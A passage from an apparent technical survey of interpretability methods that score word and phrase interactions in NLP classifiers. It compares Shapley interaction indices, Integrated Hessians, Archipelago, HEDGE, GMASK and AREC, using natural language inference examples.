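In the dependent case, removing "women" lowers the model's score by 0.45 when "men" is present, but by only 0.05 when "men" has already been removed. The interaction is the difference between these two drops. In the additive case, removing "women" lowers the score by 0.25 whether or not "men" is present. In the redundant case, either word is almost enough by itself, so removing "women" lowers the score only a little unless "men" has also been removed.

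Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, define interaction more broadly, as the change in the importance of one part of a text when another part is removed. They show that the second difference is a special case, in which a part's importance is the drop in probability when that part is removed. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe the second difference geometrically. If the four outputs are plotted as heights above the corners of a rectangle, the second difference is zero exactly when all four points lie on one plane.

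The size of an interaction depends on the scale of the output. Chen and colleagues use probabilities, whereas Tsang and colleagues use logits, the scores before the softmax function. The additive case has no interaction when measured in probabilities, but converting its four probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), gives a second difference of 1.07. Two methods can therefore give different results on whether a pair interacts, even when they use the same model and texts.

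The score also depends on what replaces a removed word. Chen and colleagues use a padding token. They mention random substitutes from the dataset as an alternative, but averaging over many substitutes takes more computation. Neither option is neutral for NLI. A random substitute for "men" could be "girls", which would change the relation to "women" instead of removing it, and padding produces sentences unlike those in the training data.

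### Averaging over contexts

The interaction between two words also depends on the other words in the text. Suppose the nouns in the dependent case have an interaction of 0.40 when the verbs are missing. Once "running" and "walking" are restored, the verbs alone may be enough for a contradiction, and the interaction between the nouns might fall to 0.05.

The Shapley interaction index averages over all such contexts. It extends the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings by working out what each player adds, on average, to every possible team. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the winnings. For a text of *n* words, the index is

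φ(*a*, *b*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*n* − 1)! ] × *I*(*a*, *b* | *S*).

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in the set, and *I*(*a*, *b* | *S*) is the second difference when the only other words present are those in *S*. If the two verbs count as a single feature, there are three features and two contexts, each with a weight of ½. The index is then ½ × 0.40 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.225.

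The weights add up to 1, and each context size gets an equal share. For a text of 22 tokens, the one context with no other words therefore counts as much as all 15,504 contexts with five other words combined. Many contexts are fragments such as "are two", so the index partly measures how a model handles text it would not normally receive.

The computation needed for an exact score doubles with every extra word. An average SNLI example has 22 tokens, so an exact calculation requires the model's output on 2²² = 4,194,304 versions of the text. Researchers therefore estimate the scores from random samples of contexts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, found that Shapley values became stable at about 1,000 samples, and that BERT needed more samples than the other models they tested. Sampling can still be slow. Janizek, Sturmfels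 and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, estimated that computing all the pairwise indices for 1,000 examples with 500 features each would take 1,000 hours, even with only 200 samples and a small network.

### Bivariate Shapley: one word's effect given another

The Shapley interaction index is symmetric, so *a* and *b* get one score between them. Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, propose a directed alternative, bivariate Shapley, which measures the effect of word *i* when word *j* is present:

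*E*(*i* given *j*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)].

The weights are those of the ordinary Shapley value, but the sum includes only sets *S* that contain *j* and not *i*.

Masoomi and colleagues illustrate their bivariate scores with the film review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful", which a neural network classed as negative. According to ordinary Shapley values for single words, "surprisingly" pushed strongly towards a positive label. According to the bivariate scores, it had no influence once "worst" was present, but "worst" kept its influence when "surprisingly" was present. "Worst" and "awful" each removed the other's influence, so they were interchangeable for this prediction.

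A score of zero therefore means that *j* makes *i* redundant. It does not mean that the words have no interaction. The weights add up to ½, so a word that always raises the output by the same amount scores half that amount with every partner. If the text consists of just the two words in the invented cases, the scores are:

| Case | Interaction | "Women" given "men" | "Men" given "women" |
|---|---|---|---|
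| Dependent | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.25 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| Redundant | −0.45 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The redundant case has the strongest interaction in absolute terms and the lowest bivariate scores. Their direction shows which word makes the other unnecessary to the model, not which word in a hypernym pair is more general.

To test the method, Masoomi and colleagues masked the features it marked as redundant, and then masked the remaining features instead. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the model's predictions stayed the same for 100% of reviews in the first test and 54% in the second. This comparison is lopsided, because the redundant words made up only 3.5% of the text. The result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is more convincing, because masking the redundant 77.7% of features left every prediction unchanged, while masking the other 22.3% left only 13.4% of predictions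 unchanged.

Computing the scores for one film review by random sampling took 207 seconds. A faster approximation took 1.9 seconds but was slightly less accurate.

### Integrated Hessians: derivatives instead of deletions

Another approach is to change the input gradually. Integrated gradients, an established method for scoring single features, starts from a neutral baseline *x*′ and moves in a straight line to the real input *x*. Along the way, it adds up how sensitive the output is to feature *i*:

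φᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

This score is itself a function of the input, so Janizek and colleagues apply the same method to it a second time. The result measures how much feature *j* contributes to the importance of feature *i*. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. For two different features, the formula is

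Γᵢⱼ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²*f*(*x*′ + αβ(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ dα dβ.

The scores for all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Janizek and colleagues call this interaction completeness and argue that the size of a score would be hard to interpret without it.

The simplest example is XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The contradiction between "women" and "men" has the same structure if "women" is 0 and "men" is 1, because the label depends on whether the two subjects differ. Integrated gradients gives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same scores, since the output is 0 for both. Integrated Hessians distinguishes them by giving (1, 1) a negative interaction, because two inputs that would each raise the output alone cancel out.

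As a side effect of completeness, Integrated Hessians can report separate effects in a function that has none. Take the function *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ with a baseline of zero and both inputs equal to 1. The output is 1 and depends entirely on the two inputs together, and the second difference is also 1. Integrated Hessians gives Γ₁₂ = Γ₂₁ = ¼ and splits the remaining ½ equally between Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂, which pair each feature with itself.

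The method needs second derivatives, but networks built from ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, consist of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero. The method would therefore find no interactions in them. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called SoftPlus, (1/β) ln(1 + *e*^(β*x*)), without retraining the network, so the explanation describes a slightly different model from the original.

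In timing tests, Integrated Hessians was slower than other methods with few features but faster than most with 500, because graphics processors can calculate many second derivatives in parallel. On simulated data with known interactions, it found the largest ones quickly. According to the paper's text, it outperformed every other method, but a figure caption lists one exception, the sampled Shapley interaction index, which takes far longer to compute.

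In a sentiment analysis example, the language model DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler network classified the sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its main interactions, such as that between "movie" and "bad", were negative, which suggests that it had not learned how negation works.

### Archipelago: separating detection from effect

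Tsang and colleagues argue that a second difference shows whether words interact, but not whether they raise or lower the prediction. Suppose that a blank review has a sentiment score of 0, that "bad" or "awful" alone scores −1, and that the two together score −1.2. The second difference is −1.2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 0.8. It is positive because adding the second word lowers the score by only 0.2, instead of 1, but a reader may take it to mean that the pair made the review look favourable.

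Their method, Archipelago, therefore has two parts. ArchDetect decides which words interact, and ArchAttribute measures the effect of the interacting words as a group. If *T* is a set of words, its attribution is

φ(*T*) = *f*(only *T* present) − *f*(blank text).

For "bad" and "awful", this gives −1.2. In a text that contained only "women" and "men", it would give the same score, 0.55, in the dependent, additive and redundant cases, so the score is of little use unless ArchDetect has first established that the words interact.

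ArchDetect replaces the Shapley index's long list of contexts with two. For words that are either present or absent, it calculates

½ [*I*(*a*, *b* | all other words)² + *I*(*a*, *b* | no other words)²].

Squaring the second differences stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out. An average SNLI example then needs 508 versions of the text instead of about four million: the full text, the blank text, 22 with one token removed, 22 with one token kept, 231 with two removed and 231 with two kept. The number of versions grows with the square of the text's length, so a 1,000-token prompt would still need about a million.

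The saving depends on Tsang and colleagues' assumption that real words and blanks do not create special interactions when combined. Blanks are probably harmless in their example, a string of insults, but in NLI a blank can change the relation between the sentences. If the premise is "Two women are running" and the hypothesis is "Two men are running", masking "men" is meant only to remove the contradiction. It might also create an entailment, because the premise entails "Two are running".

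ArchDetect then merges pairs that share a word. If it detects an interaction between "women" and "men" and another between "men" and "walking", it merges them into a single set of three words. Merging keeps the explanation compact and allows the attributions to add up to the total change in output. However, it loses the information about which words were paired, which is what explains an NLI label.

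*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) compares such methods by the formal properties they satisfy. Integrated Hessians satisfies five of the six properties, all except set attribution. This property requires that, in a function such as *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃, the effect of *x*₁*x*₂ be attributed entirely to the pair *x*₁ and *x*₂. ArchAttribute satisfies it by design. Archipelago remains a standard comparison for newer methods, including *H-Sets* (2026), which searches for groups of interacting features in image classifiers.

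### Attention attribution: scoring the links inside the model

Attention assigns a weight to every pair of tokens, but a large weight does not mean that the link matters to the prediction, so the weights can't simply be used as interaction scores. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) found in *Self-Attention Attribution* that BERT often assigned large weights to links from tokens to the separator between the sentences, although those links contributed little to the output.

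They apply integrated gradients to the attention weights instead of the words. If *A* contains all the weights in a layer and *a*ᵢⱼ is the weight that links tokens *i* and *j* in one head, the score for that link is

*a*ᵢⱼ × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(α*A*) / ∂*a*ᵢⱼ dα,

where *F* is the model's output. When α is 0, no token in the layer draws on any other, and when α is 1, the weights have their real values. Hao and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps, and scoring a 128-token input took about one second on a graphics card.

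In one MNLI example that BERT classified as a contradiction, the highest-scoring interactions were between "don't" in the premise and "I know" in the hypothesis. In an entailment example, BERT first combined information within each sentence and then linked "supplement" in one to "add something extra" in the other. SpanEx's annotators marked these kinds of phrase pairs by hand.

Hao and colleagues also tested the scores by changing the model and its inputs. When they kept only the 10% of attention heads with the highest scores, accuracy on MNLI was about 60%, compared with about 40% when they chose the heads by an established method. They then inserted high-scoring word patterns into other examples. Adding a single pattern to the premise reduced BERT's accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87% to 0.8%. The method had found links that strongly influence the model, but such a large drop from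 a few inserted words also shows that the model does not compare the sentences well.

Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "women" already contains information from the rest of the text, so a link between "women" and "men" may reflect more than those two words. Zero attention is also a questionable starting point. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) points out that setting attention to zero does not put a standard transformer in a neutral state, since other heads and the connections that bypass attention stay active.

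### Which scores are interactions in the strict sense

The next table summarises the pair scores. The third column shows whether a score must be zero when two words have only separate effects.

| Score | What it measures | Zero if effects only add up? | Cost for 22 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Average second difference over all contexts | Yes | About 4 million texts, unless sampled |
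| Bivariate Shapley | Effect of one word when the other is present | No | About 4 million texts, unless sampled |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives on the way from a baseline | Yes | Second derivatives at many points |
| ArchDetect | Squared second difference in two contexts | Yes | 508 texts |
| ArchAttribute | Joint effect of a group | No | Two texts per group |
| Attention attribution | Contribution of an attention link | No | 20 gradient calculations per layer |

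Sun and colleagues built token-pair explanations for SNLI and FEVER using bivariate Shapley, raw attention weights and a layer-by-layer form of attention attribution. All three scores can be nonzero even when the words' effects merely add up, so a high score shows that two tokens are jointly important or strongly linked, but not necessarily that they interact.

### Splitting a text from the top

A pair score covers two words, while an explanation often needs phrases. HEDGE, the top-down method by Chen and colleagues, finds them by cutting a text into smaller and smaller spans:

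1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible cut, calculate the interaction between the text on its two sides.
3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score the two new spans.
5. Repeat from step 2 until only single words remain.

HEDGE scores interactions between spans with the Shapley index, treating each span as a player. To save time, it uses only neighbouring spans as context (two in the experiments). A span's importance is the probability of the predicted label minus the highest probability of any other label when the span is the model's only input.

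The table below works through "not a bad film", with invented interactions and a slash for each possible cut:

| Step | Interaction at each possible cut | Spans after the lowest cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not / a bad film: 0.30; not a / bad film: 0.35; not a bad / film: 0.05 | "not a bad", "film" |
| 2 | not / a bad: 0.32; not a / bad: 0.28 | "not a", "bad", "film" |
| 3 | not / a: 0.01 | four single words |

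Suppose the model predicts "positive", and "not a bad" alone has a probability of 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative. Its importance is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If "bad" alone has 0.08 for positive and 0.92 for negative, its importance is −0.84. The tree then shows that "not" reverses the effect of "bad". Chen and colleagues found this pattern in a real review containing "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, and HEDGE isolated the phrase at the first step. An LSTM, an older type of network, failed to capture the connection between "not" and "bad" and classified the review as negative.

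### What HEDGE's experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on film reviews from two datasets, SST (short texts) and IMDB (longer ones). They removed the 20% of words that HEDGE scored as most important and measured how far the predicted label's probability fell. For BERT, the average drop was 0.479 on SST and 0.411 on IMDB. The simplest rival method, which removes each word in turn and ranks the words by the effect, gave drops of 0.464 and 0.335. The test used only single words, from the bottom of each tree, so it provides little evidence about the phrases higher up.

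One test of HEDGE's phrases took the most important phrase in each review and scattered its words around the text. If the words work as a unit, this should lower the predicted probability. The probability fell by 0.124 for BERT on SST, but by only 0.020 for the LSTM and 0.016 for a convolutional network. Scattering the words also makes the text ungrammatical, so part of BERT's drop could come from sensitivity to word order. The size of the drop also depends on the implementation. It was 0.033 for BERT on SST when Zhang and colleagues rebuilt HEDGE and repeated the test.

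Nine crowd workers also tried to guess the model's prediction from the most important words or phrase in each of 100 IMDB reviews. With HEDGE's explanations of the LSTM, 89% of the guesses matched the prediction, compared with 85% for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions for altered copies of a text. With HEDGE's explanations of BERT, 75% matched, although BERT was the most accurate of the three models, perhaps because its predictions are harder to explain with one short phrase.

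HEDGE splits text where the interaction score is lowest, so it separates words with a strong negative interaction before words that don't interact at all. This weakness is not obvious in film reviews, but two logical functions illustrate it. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so its second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. OR outputs 1 if either input is 1, so its second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The inputs interact equally strongly in both functions, but HEDGE keeps the AND pair together and separates the OR pair immediately.

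Zhang and colleagues tested this with 2,048 artificial models made of AND and OR operations, whose true groups were known. They scored each method with F1, a measure that penalises both missed groups and false ones. HEDGE scored 46.02 when AND joined the inputs at the lowest level and 0 when OR did. It could not score perfectly because its trees join two parts at a time, while the true groups could be larger.

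The running example resembles a logical OR, since the nouns and the verbs can each justify the label. The resulting interaction is negative, so HEDGE would cut between them, although an explanation should show that the two reasons overlap.

### Building phrases from single words

Agglomerative contextual decomposition, the method of Singh and colleagues, builds phrases up from single words. To score a group of words, it splits every layer's output into β, which comes from the group, and γ, which comes from everything else. The two always add up to the real output. At a ReLU layer, for instance, β becomes ReLU(β) and γ becomes ReLU(β + γ) − ReLU(β). At the last layer, β is the group's score. Scoring a group takes about as long as one ordinary run of the model.

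The method puts single words in a queue and repeatedly takes out the highest-scoring groups. For each group, it creates new candidates by adding one neighbouring word, and ranks them by how much the added word changes the score. In "not very good", the candidate "very good" is ranked by its score minus the score of "good". The score of "very" by itself is not subtracted, so a word with a high score of its own can be added to a group even if it does not interact with it. The method also needs a splitting rule for each type of layer, and Janizek and colleagues note that extending these rules to self-attention, on which BERT depends, is not straightforward.

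Zhang and colleagues' interaction trees also start with single words, but they merge two neighbours at each step. They measure an interaction *B* by treating the words as one player in the Shapley calculation and subtracting the words' separate values. In "he is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together mean a novice, which neither word means alone. The method merges the neighbours *a* and *b* with the highest value of

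*r*(*a*, *b*) = |*B*(*a*, *b*)| / [ |*B*(*a*, *b*)| + |*B*(*a*′, *a*)| + |*B*(*b*, *b*′)| + |φ(*a*)| + |φ(*b*)| ],

where *a*′ and *b*′ are the neighbours on either side and φ is each part's own contribution. The ratio is high when *a* and *b* interact more with each other than with their surroundings. Because it ignores signs, the method handles both kinds of logical function, with F1 scores of 45.02 for AND groups and 45.62 for OR groups.

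The trees rarely match grammar. On SST, the F1 score between BERT's trees and those of a grammatical parser was 17.67. A tree that splits off the first word each time scored 47.35. On a task that involves judging whether sentences are grammatical, the scores were 36.06 and 60.46. A method that follows a model's interactions may therefore produce groups that people would not recognise as phrases.

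Chen and colleagues also tried a bottom-up version of HEDGE, which performed worse. The interaction between "waste" and "good" in "a waste of good performance", for example, appeared only at the last merge. They suggest that scores for many small pieces contain larger errors, and that an early mistake affects every later merge.

### Joining words that are far apart

All three methods can group only neighbouring text, which seems to do little harm for sentiment. Zhang and colleagues checked whether distant parts of SST reviews interacted more strongly than the neighbours their method had merged. Over the first five merges, this happened at most 3% of the time for BERT and 19% for an LSTM.

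Restricting a tree to joining only neighbours matters more in NLI. In an MNLI example from Ju and colleagues, the premise describes a buffet as "available" and the hypothesis is that a place "has a" buffet. BERT answered "entailment", and those two expressions were key to its answer. Such a tree did not connect them until it had merged the whole input.

Ju and colleagues remove the restriction. At each step, their method compares every pair of word groups, wherever they are in the text, and merges the pair with the strongest interaction. The score is

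φ(*a*, *b*) = |score of *a* − score of *a* without *b*| + |score of *b* − score of *b* without *a*|.

If a group's score is the drop in probability when it is missing, both terms equal the size of the second difference. In the running example, the method could merge "women" with "men" at the first step and "running" with "walking" at the second. Because it uses absolute values, the method can also merge redundant words, which avoids HEDGE's problem with OR.

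The tests used BERT with SST and 1,000 MNLI examples. Removing the 10% or 20% of words that the method ranked highest lowered the predicted label's probability by an average of 62.8 percentage points across the two datasets, compared with 56.2 for LIME and 54.7 for HEDGE. A more direct comparison used the same method with and without the restriction to neighbours. The unrestricted version found words that were more important on both datasets, whatever share of words was removed. Merging at random brought no improvement on MNLI, so having more groups to choose from does not explain the result.

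These tests still remove words, and the method divides a group's score equally among its members. The tests show that the groups contain influential words, but not that the method paired the right words with each other.

Allowing the method to join distant words increases the computation it needs. An average SNLI example has 22 tokens, which form 21 pairs of neighbours but 231 pairs in total. Recalculating every pair after each merge would take 1,771 comparisons, a number that grows with the cube of the length. Keeping the scores of unchanged pairs would reduce this to 441. Each comparison takes longer when the underlying importance score requires sampling, as LIME does.

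Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, try to make the process faster. Their method, Poincaré Explanation, places words in hyperbolic space, where the room available grows so quickly with distance from the centre that trees fit naturally. It learns two maps into this space, one that groups words by label and one that reproduces the distances between words in a grammatical parse. It then joins words according to

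cost(*a*, *b*) = −φ(*a*, *b*) + α₁ × label distance + ½α₂ × (depth of *a* + depth of *b*),

where φ is the pair's contribution, depth is a word's distance from the centre of the grammatical map, and α₁ and α₂ set the weight of each part. A low cost means that two words belong together. The method orders pairs by cost and builds a tree much as a standard algorithm finds the shortest network connecting a set of towns.

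It was six times as fast as the LIME version of Ju and colleagues' method. It also found more influential words than the version based on leaving words out. Deleting its top 20% of words lowered the probability by 0.235 more on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and by 0.067 more on Yelp reviews.

Poincaré Explanation is fast partly because it uses a simpler measure, estimating a contribution as the drop in output when the words are missing. In the invented cases, this joint drop is 0.55 whether the words are dependent, additive or redundant. Its trees also contain information from a grammatical parser, so a connection between two words may reflect the parse instead of the classifier's reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues tested it on reviews and question classification, but not on sentence pairs.

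Neither method uses the boundary between premise and hypothesis. Such a method might first merge "two" with "women", or produce a group such as "women", "men" and "running" without showing which words correspond. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore start with scores for pairs of tokens, one from each sentence, and group those into pairs of spans.

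## How are phrase pairs across the two sentences found?

Researchers have looked for matching words in the premise and hypothesis by masking groups of words or by masking the links between words. SpanEx instead groups words that attend to each other.

### Masking groups of words

*Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng et al., 2021) introduces GMASK (Group Mask), which sorts words from both sentences into groups and keeps or drops each group as a whole. Suppose the groups in the running example are "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". Each group contains a contrast, so the model can still predict "contradiction" from one group alone. If the groups are instead "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men", neither contains a contrast. GMASK uses such differences to learn which words belong together.

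It learns two sets of probabilities: φ, the probability that a word belongs to a given group, and ψ, the probability that the mask keeps a given group. It adjusts them to minimise

CE(*y*, *ỹ*) − γ₁[*H*(*Z*₁) + *H*(*Z*₂)] + γ₂*H*(*G*).

The first term, the cross-entropy, is low when the kept words lead to the same label as the full text. *H* is entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly. *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ describe how the words of each sentence are distributed over the groups, so the second term pushes every group to include words from both sentences. *G* is the choice of group, and the third term concentrates importance on one group or a few. The researchers set γ₁ to 10 and γ₂ to 1.

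A word's final score is the sum of φ × ψ over all groups. As an invented example, suppose the noun group has ψ = 0.9 and the verb group has ψ = 0.1. If "women" belongs to the noun group with probability 0.8, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If "running" belongs to the verb group with probability 0.8, its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The verb group can have a low ψ even though the verbs could justify the label just as well, because the third term favours a single reason.

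The computation GMASK needs grows with the number of words times the number of groups, rather than with the square of the number of words, because it doesn't score every pair. To save more time, a simpler method first picks the ten most important words. This method scores words individually, so it can discard a word before GMASK can pair it with another.

Chen and colleagues tested GMASK on three paraphrase datasets and on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. They removed up to ten words in order of importance and averaged the fall in the predicted label's probability. For BERT on e-SNLI, the average fall was 0.319 with GMASK, 0.310 with the next best method and 0.292 with masking words individually. The gap was larger on the paraphrase dataset Quora, where GMASK's average was 0.309 and the next best was 0.232. GMASK was also better at ranking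 unimportant words. In a test that compares removing the least important words first with removing the most important first, it scored 0.576 on e-SNLI, against 0.369 for the next best method. Four words were enough to reproduce about 80% of BERT's predictions on every dataset except the one with the longest sentences.

In one contradiction example from e-SNLI, a man plays an electric guitar on stage in the premise and a banjo on the floor in the hypothesis. A method that masks words individually ranked "man" and "a" among the four most important words. GMASK gave those two words low scores and gave "guitar" and "banjo" high scores.

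These tests measure the scores of single words, not the groups. A group of four words also doesn't show which words pair with each other. Because the objective forces words from both sentences into each group, finding two words in the same group is weak evidence that the model compares them.

### Building the pairs into the model

Swanson, Yu and Lei (2020), in *Rationalizing Text Matching*, instead designed a model that has to choose word pairs before it can classify. They used optimal transport, a mathematical theory of how to move goods from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. Each premise word starts with an equal share of the goods, and each hypothesis word has to receive an equal share. The cost *C*ᵢⱼ of moving goods from word *i* to word *j* is low when their vectors are similar. The method looks for the amounts *P*ᵢⱼ that minimise

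Σ *C*ᵢⱼ*P*ᵢⱼ,

subject to every word sending or receiving exactly its share.

Here are some invented costs for the content words of the running example:

| | men | walking |
|---|---|---|
| women | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| running | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Each word has a weight of ½. Matching "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking" gives a total of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.25. Matching "women" with "walking" and "running" with "men" gives 0.85, so the method chooses the first matching, which has the lower total.

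For sentences of *n* and *m* words, there is always an optimal solution with at most *n* + *m* − 1 links. In an average SNLI example, that is 21 of the 112 possible links, which is still too many to read easily. Swanson and colleagues therefore add dummy words, whose links contribute nothing to the total being minimized. To get exactly *k* pairs, they add *m* − *k* dummies to the *n*-word sentence and *n* − *k* to the *m*-word sentence. With *k* = 1 in the example, each sentence gets one dummy. "Running" and "walking" are linked to the dummies, which leaves "women" and "men" as the only real pair.

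The Sinkhorn algorithm finds an approximate solution by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table until they add up to the required totals. Each step is differentiable, so training on NLI labels can change the word vectors, which changes the pairs. The model then averages the vectors of the selected words and passes the result to a small network, which outputs the label. In ordinary attention models, the layers after the attention step make it hard to trace a prediction to particular links.

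The e-SNLI results below include F1, which measures overlap with the words that people highlighted:

| Model | Share of tokens selected | Accuracy with selected links | Accuracy with all links | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 pairs | 29.6% | 81.3% | – | 39.8 |
| Exactly 4 pairs | 38.7% | 81.4% | – | 35.4 |
| Ordinary attention | 37.9% | 76.3% | 82.1% | 32.2 |
| Sparse attention | 12.5% | 63.5% | 75.0% | 17.2 |

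Choosing three pairs lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary attention that uses every link. The comparison in the middle column puts the attention models at a disadvantage because they were not trained to use only some of their links. The reduction in pairs was larger on long texts. In matching news articles, six sentence pairs gave a precision of 96.6%, while sparse attention needed 330 pairs for 97.1%. On another dataset, training took 3.3 times as long as with attention.

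The classifier receives only the selected words' vectors, but a recurrent network processes each full sentence before the matching step, so the vector for "women" can include information about "running". Any selected hypothesis word's vector could also carry information about a shortcut elsewhere in the hypothesis. Unmatched words, or danglers, are another difficulty. In "Two women are running for a bus", the method would probably pair the identical words and match "for a bus" with a dummy, so the explanation would omit the reason for the neutral label.

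### Masking links in a trained model

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment Rationale for Natural Language Inference*, object that models with built-in phrase pairs lose accuracy and cannot explain an already trained model. Their method, AREC, works on trained models that use attention between the sentences. It keeps all the words but removes links between the sentences.

The mask *Z* is a table of ones and zeros with a row for each premise word and a column for each hypothesis word. A zero removes the attention between two words. AREC looks for the mask that minimises

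λ₀ × (change in the model's scores) + λ₁ × (number of links kept) + λ₂ × (number of ragged corners).

The first term is the Euclidean distance between the three label scores before and after masking. Requiring the scores to stay close is stricter than requiring the same label, since many different masks could leave the label unchanged. The second term favours short explanations.

The third term counts the two-by-two windows of the table that contain exactly three ones. Suppose the mask keeps the links from "two" to "two", from "two" to "men" and from "women" to "men", but not from "women" to "two". These three links form an L shape and incur a penalty. Adding the fourth link removes the penalty by completing a rectangle, which corresponds to the phrase pair "two women" and "two men". Keeping only the links from "two" to "two" and from "women" to "men" also avoids the penalty, with fewer links.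 The term therefore discourages L shapes but does not specifically reward phrase pairs.

An average SNLI example has 2¹¹² possible masks (about 5 × 10³³), so AREC replaces the mask's ones and zeros with random variables and adjusts their probabilities by gradient descent. It sets λ₀ to 1 and the other two weights to 0.15 times the share of sampled masks that preserve the label, so brevity counts for little until the mask is faithful. For BERT, it applies one mask to every head in every layer.

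Jiang and colleagues compared AREC with other methods on BERT and SNLI. For methods that only rank links, they kept adding links until the change in the model's scores was close to AREC's. Two annotators rated the readability of 300 explanations from 1 to 5:

| Method | Change in scores | Links kept | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREC | 0.36 | 6.05% | 3.98 |
| Attention weights | 0.45 | 27.91% | 2.19 |
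| LIME | 0.44 | 39.69% | 2.42 |
| DiffMask, a learned mask | 1.00 | 14.40% | 3.08 |

In a sentence pair of average length, 6.05% is about seven links. The researchers acknowledge that AREC directly optimises the quantities in the second and third columns, so the human ratings are stronger evidence. Another test kept more and more of the top-ranked links and measured how far the scores moved. AREC did better than attention weights for BERT (0.43 against 0.52, where lower is better) but worse for ESIM, an older recurrent model (0.40 against 0.24).

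They also checked whether the explanations contained the right pair, using a test set in which the two sentences differ by a single word or phrase. The decomposable attention model, a small network that compares word vectors directly, included the differing pair in 67% of its explanations and had an accuracy of 49%. The figures were 83% and 67% for ESIM, and 90% and 95% for BERT. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but ESIM linked the right words more often than it gave the right label, so a model can link two phrases without recognising how they are related.

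The best evidence for AREC comes from changing the models. For "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", AREC showed a model linking the identical words and wrongly answering "entailment". The researchers then allowed only links between identical verbs and between phrases with the same role, such as the one who advises. Without retraining, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples with this kind of word overlap rose from 43.02% to 96.26%, and ESIM's rose from 0.18% to 99.10%, which shows that the links influence the prediction. But when the premise contained the whole hypothesis as a grammatical unit, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed examples fell from 3.82% to 0.24%.

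In BERT, the mask covers attention between premise words and hypothesis words, but not attention to or from the CLS and separator tokens. "Women" can therefore affect the CLS vector in one layer, and the CLS vector can affect "men" in the next. A mask with few links may preserve the prediction partly because BERT still compares the sentences through these tokens, and the explanation doesn't show that comparison.

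### From attention to ranked phrase pairs

Ray Choudhury and colleagues do not search for a mask. They take attention weights that the model has already computed and turn them into phrase pairs in six steps:

1. Choose one attention head in the last layer.
2. Keep only its weights between tokens in different sentences.
3. Treat the tokens as the nodes of a graph and the weights as directed links.
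4. Use the Louvain algorithm to divide the nodes into groups, called communities, with strong links inside each one.
5. Join neighbouring tokens from the same sentence and community into spans.
6. Pair the premise spans with the hypothesis spans, and rank the pairs by the total weight of the links between them.

The graph is bipartite, so every link runs between the two sentences. If a community contains "two", "women" and "running" from the premise and "men" from the hypothesis, step 5 gives the premise spans "two women" and "running", because "are" separates them. Step 6 then gives the pairs ("two women", "men") and ("running", "men"). Pairing spans only within a community avoids testing every possible span pair.

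The method needs a single head because Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue against combining heads, which can capture different kinds of relation. They choose the head in one of two ways. The first, Classifier Weight, starts from the classifier's score for the predicted label, the sum of *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ. It cuts the CLS vector and the weights into 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head, and chooses the slice *j* with the highest value of

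Σ sign(*c*ⱼ,ᵢ) × *w*ⱼ,ᵢ.

The second method, Scalar Mix, freezes the encoder and trains a new classifier on a weighted sum of the 12 slices. The slice with the largest learned weight determines the head. This head is used for every input, whereas Classifier Weight can select a different one for each.

### The Louvain algorithm on the running example

The Louvain algorithm looks for communities that contain more link weight than chance would produce. At the start, every token is a community of its own. The algorithm then moves tokens one at a time into neighbouring communities whenever this increases modularity, the difference between the actual weight inside communities and the weight expected if links were random. Moving a lone token *i* into community *C* changes modularity by

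Δ*Q* = *w*(*i*, *C*) / *m* − [out(*i*) × in(*C*) + in(*i*) × out(*C*)] / *m*².

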